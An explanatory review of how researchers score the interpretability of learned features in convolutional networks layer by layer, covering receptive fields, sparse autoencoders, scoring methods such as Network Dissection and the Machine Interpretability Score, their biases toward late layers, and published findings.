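# Comparing the interpretability of learned features across the layers of a convolutional network: causes of variation, and how to tell a trend from noise

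## What is being compared, and why scores can differ between layers

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from example images to do a visual task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Its first layer receives the pixels, each later layer receives the output of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the answer. The network learns thousands of small pattern detectors that nobody designed by hand. Interpretability researchers try to explain what these detectors respond to in terms a person can follow. They often score how understandable each detector is, average the scores within each layer, and ask whether the early, middle or late layers score highest.

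### Layers, units and receptive fields

A convolutional layer "slides a small shared kernel of weights" across the image (*Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning). A kernel is a small grid of numbers. At each position, the layer multiplies each number in the kernel by the image value beneath it and adds up the products. *Convolutions for Images*, another chapter of the textbook, works through an example with a 3 × 3 input holding the numbers 0 to 8 and a 2 × 2 kernel holding 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the top left corner the sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19, and the other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four sums form a smaller grid called the activation map.

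The numbers in the kernel determine which patterns the map detects. If the kernel is just 1 and −1 side by side, the result is zero where two horizontal neighbours are equal and non-zero where white meets black. This kernel detects vertical edges and gives only zeros for horizontal ones. In a real network, training sets the numbers.

A real layer has dozens or hundreds of kernels, and each produces its own activation map, or channel. One channel is a unit, and the image pattern it responds to is its feature. A unit has a separate value at each position, so many comparisons first reduce the map to one number per image. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024; also titled *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*) uses the mean over all positions. The number of units in a layer is its width. AlexNet, an influential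 network from 2012, has five convolutional layers with widths of 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256.

Researchers put networks of different lengths on one axis by using relative depth, which runs from 0 for the first layer analysed to 1 for the last. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) leave out the very first convolutional layers because a person can inspect those kernels directly, so their zero point lies slightly past the start of the network. They also note that position has no precise meaning where layers run in parallel, as in GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that much of this literature calls InceptionV1.

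Depth changes how much of the image a unit can draw on. The receptive field of a value in an activation map is the region of the input that can affect it. In the textbook example the value 19 depends on four input numbers; add a second layer with another 2 × 2 kernel, and its output depends on all nine. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer l has a kernel kₗ positions wide and moves it sₗ positions at a time (the stride), the receptive field after L layers has a width of

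r₀ = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁, with l running from 1 to L.

Three layers of 3 × 3 kernels with stride 1 cover an input window 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the window grows to 11 pixels, because each step in the later layers then spans two input pixels.

Early units tend to respond to colours and edges partly because their windows are small. In an ordinary photograph, a window of 7 pixels has room for an edge or a patch of colour, but not for a dog's head. The other reason is that each layer builds on the one before. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces this through five layers. The units of the first layer are mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are striped patches that respond to an edge at one angle. The next layer pools Gabor filters of similar angle into units that tolerate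 small shifts of the edge. Later units detect lines, corners and tiny curves, built from short edge segments, and then small circles and eyes. By the fifth layer, some units detect the boundaries of objects, and others crudely detect very small heads.

Training matters too, because a network is unlikely to develop detectors that its task does not need. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour grey pictures, since its input had no colour to detect.

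None of this is a strict rule. *FaCT* (2025), which presents a method for tracing a network's decisions back to visual concepts, shows a plain red surface alongside baby faces and ping-pong balls from a late layer of DenseNet-121. Its examples from an early layer are mostly dots, curves and tiles, but they include small animal legs.

### Features that no single unit holds

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns, so it is often wrong to treat each unit as one feature, as this section has done so far. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of units. A judge who looks at the top images for a polysemantic unit sees a mix of unrelated patterns, even if the layer as a whole represents the features separately.

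Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on a layer's activations. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trains one on activations from a convolutional network that classifies aircraft by type. The network's final feature stage produces 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, which Sharma splits into 49 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each position. An encoder turns each vector into 8,192 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero, and a decoder uses the result to approximate the original vector. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus 0.01 times the average size of the 8,192 numbers. The second term penalises nonzero numbers, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each position with few of them.

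Each of the 8,192 entries is a latent. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the activation vector x as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where b is a constant and each direction dᵢ is multiplied by the activation fᵢ(x) of its latent. Gorton applied the method to the same five early layers that Olah and colleagues had studied. Olah's group had been unable to categorise one unit in the second layer, and the autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied later layers with a variant that caps the number of latents active at once.

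Researchers can score latents in the same way as units, so a comparison of layers can use either. But a latent's score depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. One of Sharma's latents mainly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an aircraft's wing, but also to assorted stretches of fuselage. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a different problem, which affects the curve detectors of InceptionV1. The angle of a curve varies continuously, but an autoencoder splits it into many separate latents, and the paper attributes this splitting to the autoencoder rather than the network. A layer with many such continuous features could therefore get a different average score from a layer with few, even if their features are equally clear.

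### Four explanations for a gap

Published studies disagree about how interpretability changes across layers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report automated scores that rise over most of a network's depth, whereas *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reports concept labels that are generally most reliable at middle depth and less reliable in later layers. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because a gap between two layers' scores can arise in at least four ways.

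Scores may differ between layers because some features really are easier to understand than others. An edge at a fixed angle is easy to recognise and describe. In the fifth layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues had more trouble understanding units that seem to be a step towards detecting certain animal body parts but still respond to many other things. A lower score for these units than for edge detectors would correctly reflect that difference.

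A gap can also come from the scoring rule. Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gives a unit a high score when its activation map overlaps well with a concept from a fixed list of labels, which includes 584 classes of object, 47 textures and 11 colours. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if its concept is understandable but missing from the list. Olah and colleagues ran into this problem with units that looked to them like curve or boundary detectors. Network Dissection had matched many of these weakly to some other concept, often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. One unit labelled "cat" appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

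Scores can also differ between layers because of how units are counted and sampled. If the score is the number of different concepts that a layer's units match, a wide layer can beat a narrow one without having clearer units. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer in a version of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, they found many more matched concepts there, while classification accuracy stayed about the same. Sampling can bias a comparison because later layers typically have more units, so a random draw from the whole network would over-represent them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel avoided this by drawing a layer first and then a unit within it.

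Scores can also differ between layers by chance. In the experiment, 30 people saw each unit, and each person chose which of two images activated it more strongly. If a unit's true success rate is 80% and the 30 answers are independent, its measured score will fall between about 66% and 94% in 95% of experiments, based on the binomial distribution. Averaging over many units shrinks this error, but the study scored only 84 randomly selected units per network, spread over many layers, so few came from any one layer.

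These causes can add up. A wide late layer full of object detectors scores higher because of its width and because the list of labels is weighted toward objects, regardless of how clear its features are.

### One network, one recipe, or convolutional networks in general

The sentence "late layers are more interpretable" can be a claim about one trained network, all the networks that the same training recipe would produce, or convolutional networks in general. These claims are easily confused, but each needs different evidence because each requires the researcher to repeat a different part of the work.

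For a claim about one trained network, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and repeats the measurement with new images, new judges and, if the first round covered only some of the units, a new sample of units. Researchers sample units largely to save money. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that having human judges assess all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost around 25,000 US dollars. With an automated judge, researchers can score every unit and get a more precise result, but it still applies only to that one network.

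To support a claim about a training recipe, a researcher has to train the network several times with different random seeds and score every layer each time. Training usually starts from random weights, so a different seed produces a different network. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* reports significant differences between the internal representations of networks that varied only in their initial seed, about as large as those from training on images with different statistics. Scoring more units in one network doesn't show how much the scores vary between seeds.

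Other fields have ways to separate the two kinds of variation. In robotics, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained controllers twice on the same ten placements, then checked whether controllers from different seeds differed by more than measurement noise could explain. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides many training runs of the language model BERT and a resampling procedure that accounts for both the random seed and the limited test data. SAEs add a complication because they have their own random seeds. Retraining an SAE on an unchanged network shows how much the latents depend on the SAE's training, but not how other networks would turn out.

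A claim about convolutional networks in general needs evidence from networks that differ in design, training data and task. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* keeps sources of variation in separate sets: 20 ResNet-18 networks with different seeds, 19 networks with different architectures, and another nine, all ResNet-50, for comparing training tasks. The 20 ResNet-18 networks can support a claim only about ResNet-18 on its training set. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored 835 models, but almost all of them come from one software library, so they represent what people chose to build and share there, and the closely related designs among them are not independent evidence. The average score over all of them can also rise with depth even when the scores of many individual networks do not.

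## Choosing a score: how the main measures work

Before comparing layers, a researcher has to decide what counts as interpretable, and the common scores use quite different definitions. Suppose a unit in an early layer responds only to edges at 45 degrees, and a unit in a late layer responds only to dog heads. A person who studied enough examples could learn either one perfectly, so a score with no bias toward any depth would rate them equally, but most of the scores in use probably wouldn't.

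### Network Dissection: overlap with labelled concepts

Network Dissection takes its fixed list of concepts from Broden, an image set that Zhou and colleagues merged from several labelled collections. Broden's 1,197 classes include 468 kinds of scene, 234 object parts and 32 materials, as well as objects, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A program assigns one of the colour names to every pixel.

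The method scores a unit in four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. Call the marked region M(x) for image x.
4. Compare M(x) with the labelled region L(x) of every concept in turn.

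The comparison uses intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same type as the concept, so a texture is scored only on images with texture labels. Suppose a unit marks 60,000 pixels across the dataset, the label "dog" covers 100,000, and 20,000 belong to both. The union is 140,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.14. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit's label is the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, so ten dog detectors add only one.

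Broden has no category for an edge at a particular angle, and it merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top". The edge unit would therefore risk a wrong label, like the apparent curve detectors in InceptionV1. Zhou and colleagues show an AlexNet unit that people described as "horizontal lines" but the method labelled "crosswalk". They also asked crowd workers whether labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit. The automatic labels did best in the last convolutional layer and were less descriptive for lower layers and for textures.

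Counting unique detectors adds to the bias toward late layers. A layer that detected only colours and textures could score at most 58, the number of such labels in Broden, however many clear units it had. Colours are at a further disadvantage because they can cover far more pixels than a unit marks. If a colour covers 10% of all pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even when every marked pixel has that colour.

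### Asking people: the two-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task that uses human judges and needs no list of labels. It tests whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from examples. The participant sees reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen and images that activate it weakly on the other. Two new images, the queries, appear in the middle, and the participant has to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly.

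In a first experiment with ten people and units from GoogLeNet, participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were ordinary photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew the field.

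Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the task with crowd workers on nine networks. Each trial showed nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. After passing practice trials, workers answered 40 real trials mixed with five easy ones included to detect inattention. A unit's Human Interpretability Score (HIS) is the share of correct answers for that unit.

To build 20 tasks for a unit, the procedure takes the 200 images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. The most extreme 180 in each group become references and the other 20 become queries. Each group is less than 0.02% of ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million images. A high HIS means that people can recognise what the unit responds to most, which is easier than predicting its response to an ordinary photograph.

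Borowski and colleagues found that people could match both low-level and high-level patterns, and performance was high in most layers. People have a fair chance of recognizing the edge unit's pattern in this task. The task ranks images by the mean of the activation map, so the unit's top images will be full of diagonal edges, which makes the pattern easier to notice. This ranking does not make it easier to notice a small pattern that occurs once per image.

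But participants can also succeed without understanding the unit. If one query resembles the weakly activating references, they can rule it out and choose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had scored the ResNet-50 higher, at 83% against 80%. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 23 points above. Layers within a network could differ in the same way, for example if the weakly activating images look more alike at one depth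 than at another. Comparisons of layers using this task would ideally include the same control for each layer.

Colin and colleagues also propose two tasks without a second image to rule out. In the first, participants study examples of a feature and then click where they expect it in a new image. A heatmap shows where the feature actually fires. Let p be the share of heatmap pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The localizability score is

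s = 0.5 · p / m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

When the average pixel value falls at the 70th percentile of the heatmap (m = 0.7), a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicking has an expected score of 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.40 when m = 0.7 and equals 0.5 only if the mean is also the median. Layers with concentrated heatmaps will tend to have a higher m than layers with diffuse ones, so random clicking will tend to score lower on the concentrated ones.

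In the second task, participants describe the feature in their own words. The researchers use one model to measure how well each description fits crops from the feature's top images, and another to measure how similar different people's descriptions are. They applied both tasks to SAE latents from the last layer of each of six vision transformers. Models whose features fired in compact regions tended to score higher. If the same pattern holds between features in a single network, click scores would favour the dog-head unit over a texture or scene feature that fills the image.

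### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-choice task by replacing the participant with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim uses several vision models to turn each image into vectors, then takes the cosine similarity between the two images' vectors. Its developers fine-tuned it on human judgments of image similarity.

Write E⁺ for the nine strongly activating references, E⁻ for the nine weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the two queries. Let s(q, E) be the mean similarity between a query and the nine images in a set. The method computes how much closer each query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

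Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

It then converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 tasks.

In a task with invented similarities, the strong query has a mean similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ = 0.30. The weak query's means are 0.30 and 0.32, so Δ₋ = −0.02. The difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.32. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 2, so p = σ(2), or about 0.88. If the difference were 0.08, p would be about 0.62.

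The published formula multiplies Δ₊ − Δ₋ by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, but multiplying can't have produced the published scores. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ can't exceed 4. The formula therefore can't give a score above σ(4 × 0.16), or about 0.65, yet the average scores of the 835 models run from about 0.80 to 0.91. This step is worth checking when reimplementing the score from the paper.

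Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted only one number to human data, the constant 0.16, using 5% of the scored units. They then compared the MIS with the human scores from the earlier study. The correlation was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Each human score came from only about 30 answers, and they estimated by simulation that the resulting noise would limit the correlation across units to 0.82.

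They also used the MIS to make predictions about untested units. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high-MIS units averaged 0.99, and the low-MIS units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. A new group of 236 participants then did the human task, scoring highest on the high-MIS units, lowest on the low-MIS units, and in between on randomly chosen units.

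This is good evidence that the MIS can tell clear units from unclear ones, but weaker evidence that it is equally accurate at every depth. The correlation over units from many layers could still be 0.80 if the MIS were consistently a little too low in early layers, and that error could create a trend across layers. Averages can hide such errors. When the MIS used an older similarity model called LPIPS, the correlation for individual units fell to about 0.5, but the correlation across vision models stayed at 0.98. A researcher comparing layers would want to see agreement with human scores within each layer.

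The MIS may be biased against early features. DreamSim compares whole images, so it gives high similarities to photographs that share a subject. The dog-head unit's top images mostly show dogs and would resemble each other. The edge unit's top images might include a roof, a fence and a zebra, which a person could connect by their diagonal lines but which otherwise have little in common. The MIS also depends on the size of the margin. A person who sees a faint but reliable pattern can be right in all 20 tasks and score 1.0, whereas a machine judge with a difference of 0.08 each time scores 0.62. Not every early feature is at a disadvantage, because an overall colour is easy to detect from a whole image. Even an untrained ResNet-50, whose units depend heavily on colour, has an average MIS above chance.

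### Written descriptions tested by a judge

Another family of scores measures how well a feature can be described in words. One model writes a description from examples, and a second model uses it to predict where the feature will be active. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023 for units in language models, and researchers have since adapted it to images.

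Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply it to SAE latents. They divide each image into a grid and have a captioning model describe every cell. For a given latent they take the ten images with the highest activation. A language model reads the captions and activations of five of these images, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and proposes what the latent responds to. A language model then receives this explanation and the captions of the other five images plus five random ones, and predicts an activation for every cell. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted activations b:

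r = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (b − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the averages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the simulation score.

A judge can get a high correlation without locating the feature. For example, a test might have two cells from a strongly activating image, with true activations of 10 and 6, and two cells from a random image, both 0. A judge who can tell only which image activates strongly, and so predicts 8, 8, 0 and 0, gets a correlation of 0.94. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) analyses this shortcut for text, where a judge can get part of the score by getting only each passage's overall activation level right. In images, the shortcut is easy when a late-layer feature goes with a recognisable subject, because the captions reveal the subject.

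Other versions replace the numerical prediction with a yes-or-no question. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), the describing model sees images with the activations painted on them in blue, and the judge decides whether a single new image fits the description. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a similar score for language models. If y is 1 when the latent is active on a test example and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the judge's guess, the score over M examples is

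(1 / M) · Σ 1[ŷ = y]

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses, so it depends heavily on the mix of examples. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider a latent that is active on only 0.01% of inputs. A random test set of 1,000 inputs would contain no active example about nine times in ten, and a judge who always said no would then score 100%. Test sets therefore usually include extra examples with high activation, but this also introduces bias. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which has people rate the descriptions, chooses inputs by importance sampling, which draws informative cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. This cut labelling costs about thirtyfold.

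*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive guesses that are right with the share of active examples that the judge finds. A judge who always says no gets an F1 of zero. In the paper's early results, adding heatmaps to the example images given to the describing model typically raised F1 by about 0.2. For language models, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. It is therefore safest to compare layers using the same models, prompts and mix of test examples.

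A fixed pipeline is still biased toward features that have names, and captions are the extreme case. A captioning model will write "the head of a brown dog" for one grid cell and "part of a tiled roof" for another, but will rarely mention an edge at 45 degrees, and a language model that reads only captions can't find a pattern they leave out. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that grid size also strongly affects the quality of explanations. Showing the language model the images should help with the edge unit, although the description would still have to be precise enough to separate 45 degrees from 60. The highest-scoring units in the diffusion-model study were active on connected regions with a fixed meaning, which fits a dog head much better than scattered edges.

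Zhang and Wang raise a different problem, which concerns the average over a layer. Most studies give every latent the same weight, although a few latents do much of the work. They measure a latent's dominance on an input as its share of all activation there:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σ |fⱼ(x)|

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, so a latent with activation 3 has a dominance of 0.25 when all the others add up to 9. In the language-model SAEs studied, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable than the rest. One proposal is therefore to evaluate latents by level of dominance. In an image network, this could change which of two layers ranks as more interpretable if one of them had a few dominant latents that nobody could explain.

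### Coherence scores for latents

Coherence scores measure how well the images that activate a latent belong together, without using a description of the latent. The MonoSemanticity Score is a weighted average of the cosine similarities between all pairs of these images, as embedded by a separate vision model, the encoder. If the images resemble each other, the latent probably responds to one thing.

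The MonoSemanticity Score depends on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average similarity between images in general was 0.52 with the encoder CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, so CLIP gave higher scores to the same latents. The absolute scores therefore mean little, and a comparison of layers should use the same encoder for every layer.

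Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, where "active" means above the latent's own average in the training data. To score a latent, it samples up to 1,000 pairs of images on which the latent is active. If the two images have sets A and B, their similarity is

|A ∩ B| / ( |A ∩ B| + |A \ B| + |B \ A| )

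or the number of latents they share divided by the number active on either. Two bird photographs might both activate latents for wings, beaks and feathers, while one also activates "sky" and the other "branch". Their similarity is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The latent's score is the average over the sampled pairs.

The score is based on the idea that a latent for wings will tend to fire together with latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a latent with several unrelated meanings will fire with latents that have little to do with each other. This works for objects with a typical setting. An edge at 45 degrees appears in kitchens, forests and streets, so a latent for it would score low despite having a single meaning. The MonoSemanticity Score has the same weakness if its encoder mainly captures what an image is about. Both scores probably favour late layers for this reason.

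The Tversky score also depends on how many latents are active. If a random half of the dictionary were active on each image, two unrelated images would still have a similarity of about one third. This makes it hard to use the score to compare layers whose SAEs differ in sparsity.

Evidence that coherence matches human understanding is mixed. Filus and Pokuciński found that their score generally agreed with the MonoSemanticity Score, most strongly with DINOv3. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the MonoSemanticity Score and several standard SAE measures correlated neither with their description-based score nor with one another. A ranking of layers by coherence can't replace a ranking by how well people or language models can describe the features.

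### Class selectivity

The class selectivity index needs only the class labels that come with the dataset. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation map for each image, then average over the images of each class. Let μ₁ be the mean for the class with the highest activation and μ₂ the mean over all other classes:

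selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit with a mean activation of 4 for its favourite class and 1 for the others has a selectivity index of 0.6. The index is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it. This range holds only when activations can't be negative. With μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = −0.5, the formula gives 3, so researchers should compute the index after the step that sets negative values to zero.

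Of these scores, class selectivity has the most obvious link to depth, because a network trained to separate classes has to produce class-specific signals by its last layer. Edges occur in every class, so the edge unit would score near 0. The dog-head unit would score much higher, particularly if the dataset had a single class for dogs. A late unit could even score 1 by responding to a pattern that occurs in only one class but that nobody can recognise. Morcos and colleagues present the index as a measure of how well a unit separates classes, and they note that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

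The index also depends on the network's design. Morcos and colleagues found much lower selectivity in networks trained with batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training. They also found that selectivity was a poor guide to which units a network needs. In networks trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, removing highly selective units tended to do less damage than removing others.

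### Matching the score to the question

Most of these scores favour late layers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a late-layer advantage than it looks. The human two-choice task is the most useful check because it has the least obvious bias, provided the researcher measures how often people can answer correctly by elimination. On a score that favours late layers, an early-layer advantage would be more convincing than a late-layer one.

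| Question about a layer | Suitable score | A unit or latent scores high when | Depth the score may favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many known concepts does it detect? | Unique detectors | Its active region overlaps a labelled concept that no other unit in the layer has matched | Late, because the list has many objects and no edges or curves |
| Can people recognise what its units respond to most? | HIS | People pick the right query image | Unclear; success by elimination may vary between layers |
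| What would people probably answer, for every unit? | MIS | DreamSim separates the two queries by a wide margin | Late, because it compares whole images; strong colours may also do well |
| Can people point to its features in a new image? | Localizability | People click where the feature fires | Layers with compact features |
| Can words predict its activations? | Simulation score, judge accuracy or F1 | A description lets a judge predict new activations | Late, because objects are easy to name |
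| Do the images behind each latent belong together? | MonoSemanticity Score or Tversky score | The images resemble each other or activate the same latents | Late, because objects have typical settings |
| Do its units separate the classes? | Class selectivity index | One class activates the unit far more than the rest | Late, because training requires it |

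## What published comparisons of layers have found

Published comparisons differ on whether late layers are more interpretable, even though most of the common scores favour late layers. In image classifiers, the number of object types that a layer's units match rises towards the end of the network. People can recognise what units respond to at most depths, and in a study of nine networks only two showed a strong trend across layers. An automated score averaged over hundreds of networks falls, rises and then falls again with depth.

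### Counts of labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied their labelling method to all five convolutional layers of two copies of AlexNet, one trained to classify scenes in Places205 and the other to classify objects in ImageNet. In both networks, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The scene network had more object and part detectors, probably because a scene usually contains several objects.

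In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues also used short descriptions that people had written for each unit of the scene network. These showed the same shift, so the label list alone did not create it. Among the units whose descriptions raters accepted, the share of colour units fell from 63% in the first layer to 6% in the fifth, while the share of object units rose from 4% to 59%.

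The same descriptions give a rough measure of clarity. When a second group of raters checked the accepted descriptions against each unit's top image patches, they approved between 76% and 83% in the first four layers and 91% in the fifth. The fifth layer had the highest or joint-highest approval rate for every type of concept except object parts, so its lead is not only due to having more object units. But some of these groups are very small, with only 12 colour units and 8 material units in the fifth layer, and all of them had already passed one round of checking.

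Zhou and colleagues then compared layers in four network designs trained on Places365, a larger set of scene categories. They covered all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. In every design, the higher layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. This is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to AlexNet, but the comparison used only one trained network of each design. The team also retrained AlexNet three times from new random weights and found similar numbers of detectors, but they checked only the last convolutional layer. How much the differences between layers vary from one training run to another remains unknown.

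Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They replaced the hand-labelled images with a segmentation model, a network that labels the pixels of an image, and expanded the list of concepts to 1,825. They also defined each unit's active region as the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, but kept the IoU threshold at 0.04. These changes make the counts hard to compare with those from 2017, but layers within the study can still be compared with each other. The counts for two of the layers were as follows.

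| Layer | Object classes | Object parts | Materials | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 70 |
| conv5_3 (last convolutional layer) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 93 |

Both layers have 512 units, so width cannot explain the gap. The total rose by a third over two layers, and the number of object classes rose by as much as the total did. Among all 13 layers, conv5_3 matched the most object classes and conv5_1 the most object parts. Which layer is most interpretable therefore depends on the type of concept, although conv5_1's lead of three parts in one trained network could easily be chance.

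In the same paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the method, with the same segmentation models and thresholds, to a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. Of its 15 convolutional layers, layer 5 had the most object and part classes. That layer had 41 units for object parts and 19 for whole objects. A generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier, starting with an abstract code and ending with pixels. The result suggests that where object detectors appear depends on what the task requires, rather than simply on depth.

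### Tests with people

In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues used 45 units from the nine Inception modules of InceptionV1, the blocks of parallel layers that make up most of the network. They drew four units at random from each module and added one that they or earlier authors had picked because it looked interpretable. With photographs, the ten participants were 92% accurate overall, and their accuracy was high across most modules. A second experiment, with 80 units from every other module, replicated the main findings.

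This result rules out a collapse at any broad range of depths, but not a modest trend. Each module's score is based on about 50 answers, from ten people and five units. If the answers were independent, the sampling error at 92% would be between 7 and 8 percentage points either way. The published error of 2 points applies to the average over all modules and reflects differences between participants rather than between units. A score of 92% also leaves little room for any layer to score higher.

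Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested directly for a trend with depth, using data on 767 units from seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers. For each network, they averaged the HIS of the sampled units in each layer, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between these averages and relative depth. This correlation is 1 if the score always rises with depth, −1 if it always falls and around 0 if there is no consistent direction. Most networks showed no substantial correlation.

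The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. In both, later layers scored higher, and the correlation was strong and highly significant. The same two designs trained on ImageNet alone had much smaller correlations. Finding this pattern in both designs is more persuasive than finding it in one, because they process images very differently.

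The weak correlations in the other seven networks are harder to interpret because few units came from any one layer. In most of the convolutional networks, the researchers also sampled different types of layer, drawing units from convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of skip-connection blocks, where a network adds a block's input back to its output. If these types differ in interpretability, they add scatter unrelated to depth.

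### The machine score across 835 networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel avoided the shortage of units by using the MIS. They scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, leaving out each network's first and last layers. They averaged the score within each layer, ordered the layers of each type by relative depth and divided them into 30 bins with equal numbers of layers.

The average for convolutional and linear layers, plotted together, starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth. Two kinds of normalization layer show a similar shape, while a third, group normalization, shows no overall trend. The 30 bin averages for convolutional and linear layers have a correlation of 0.85 with depth, although individual layers are far more scattered.

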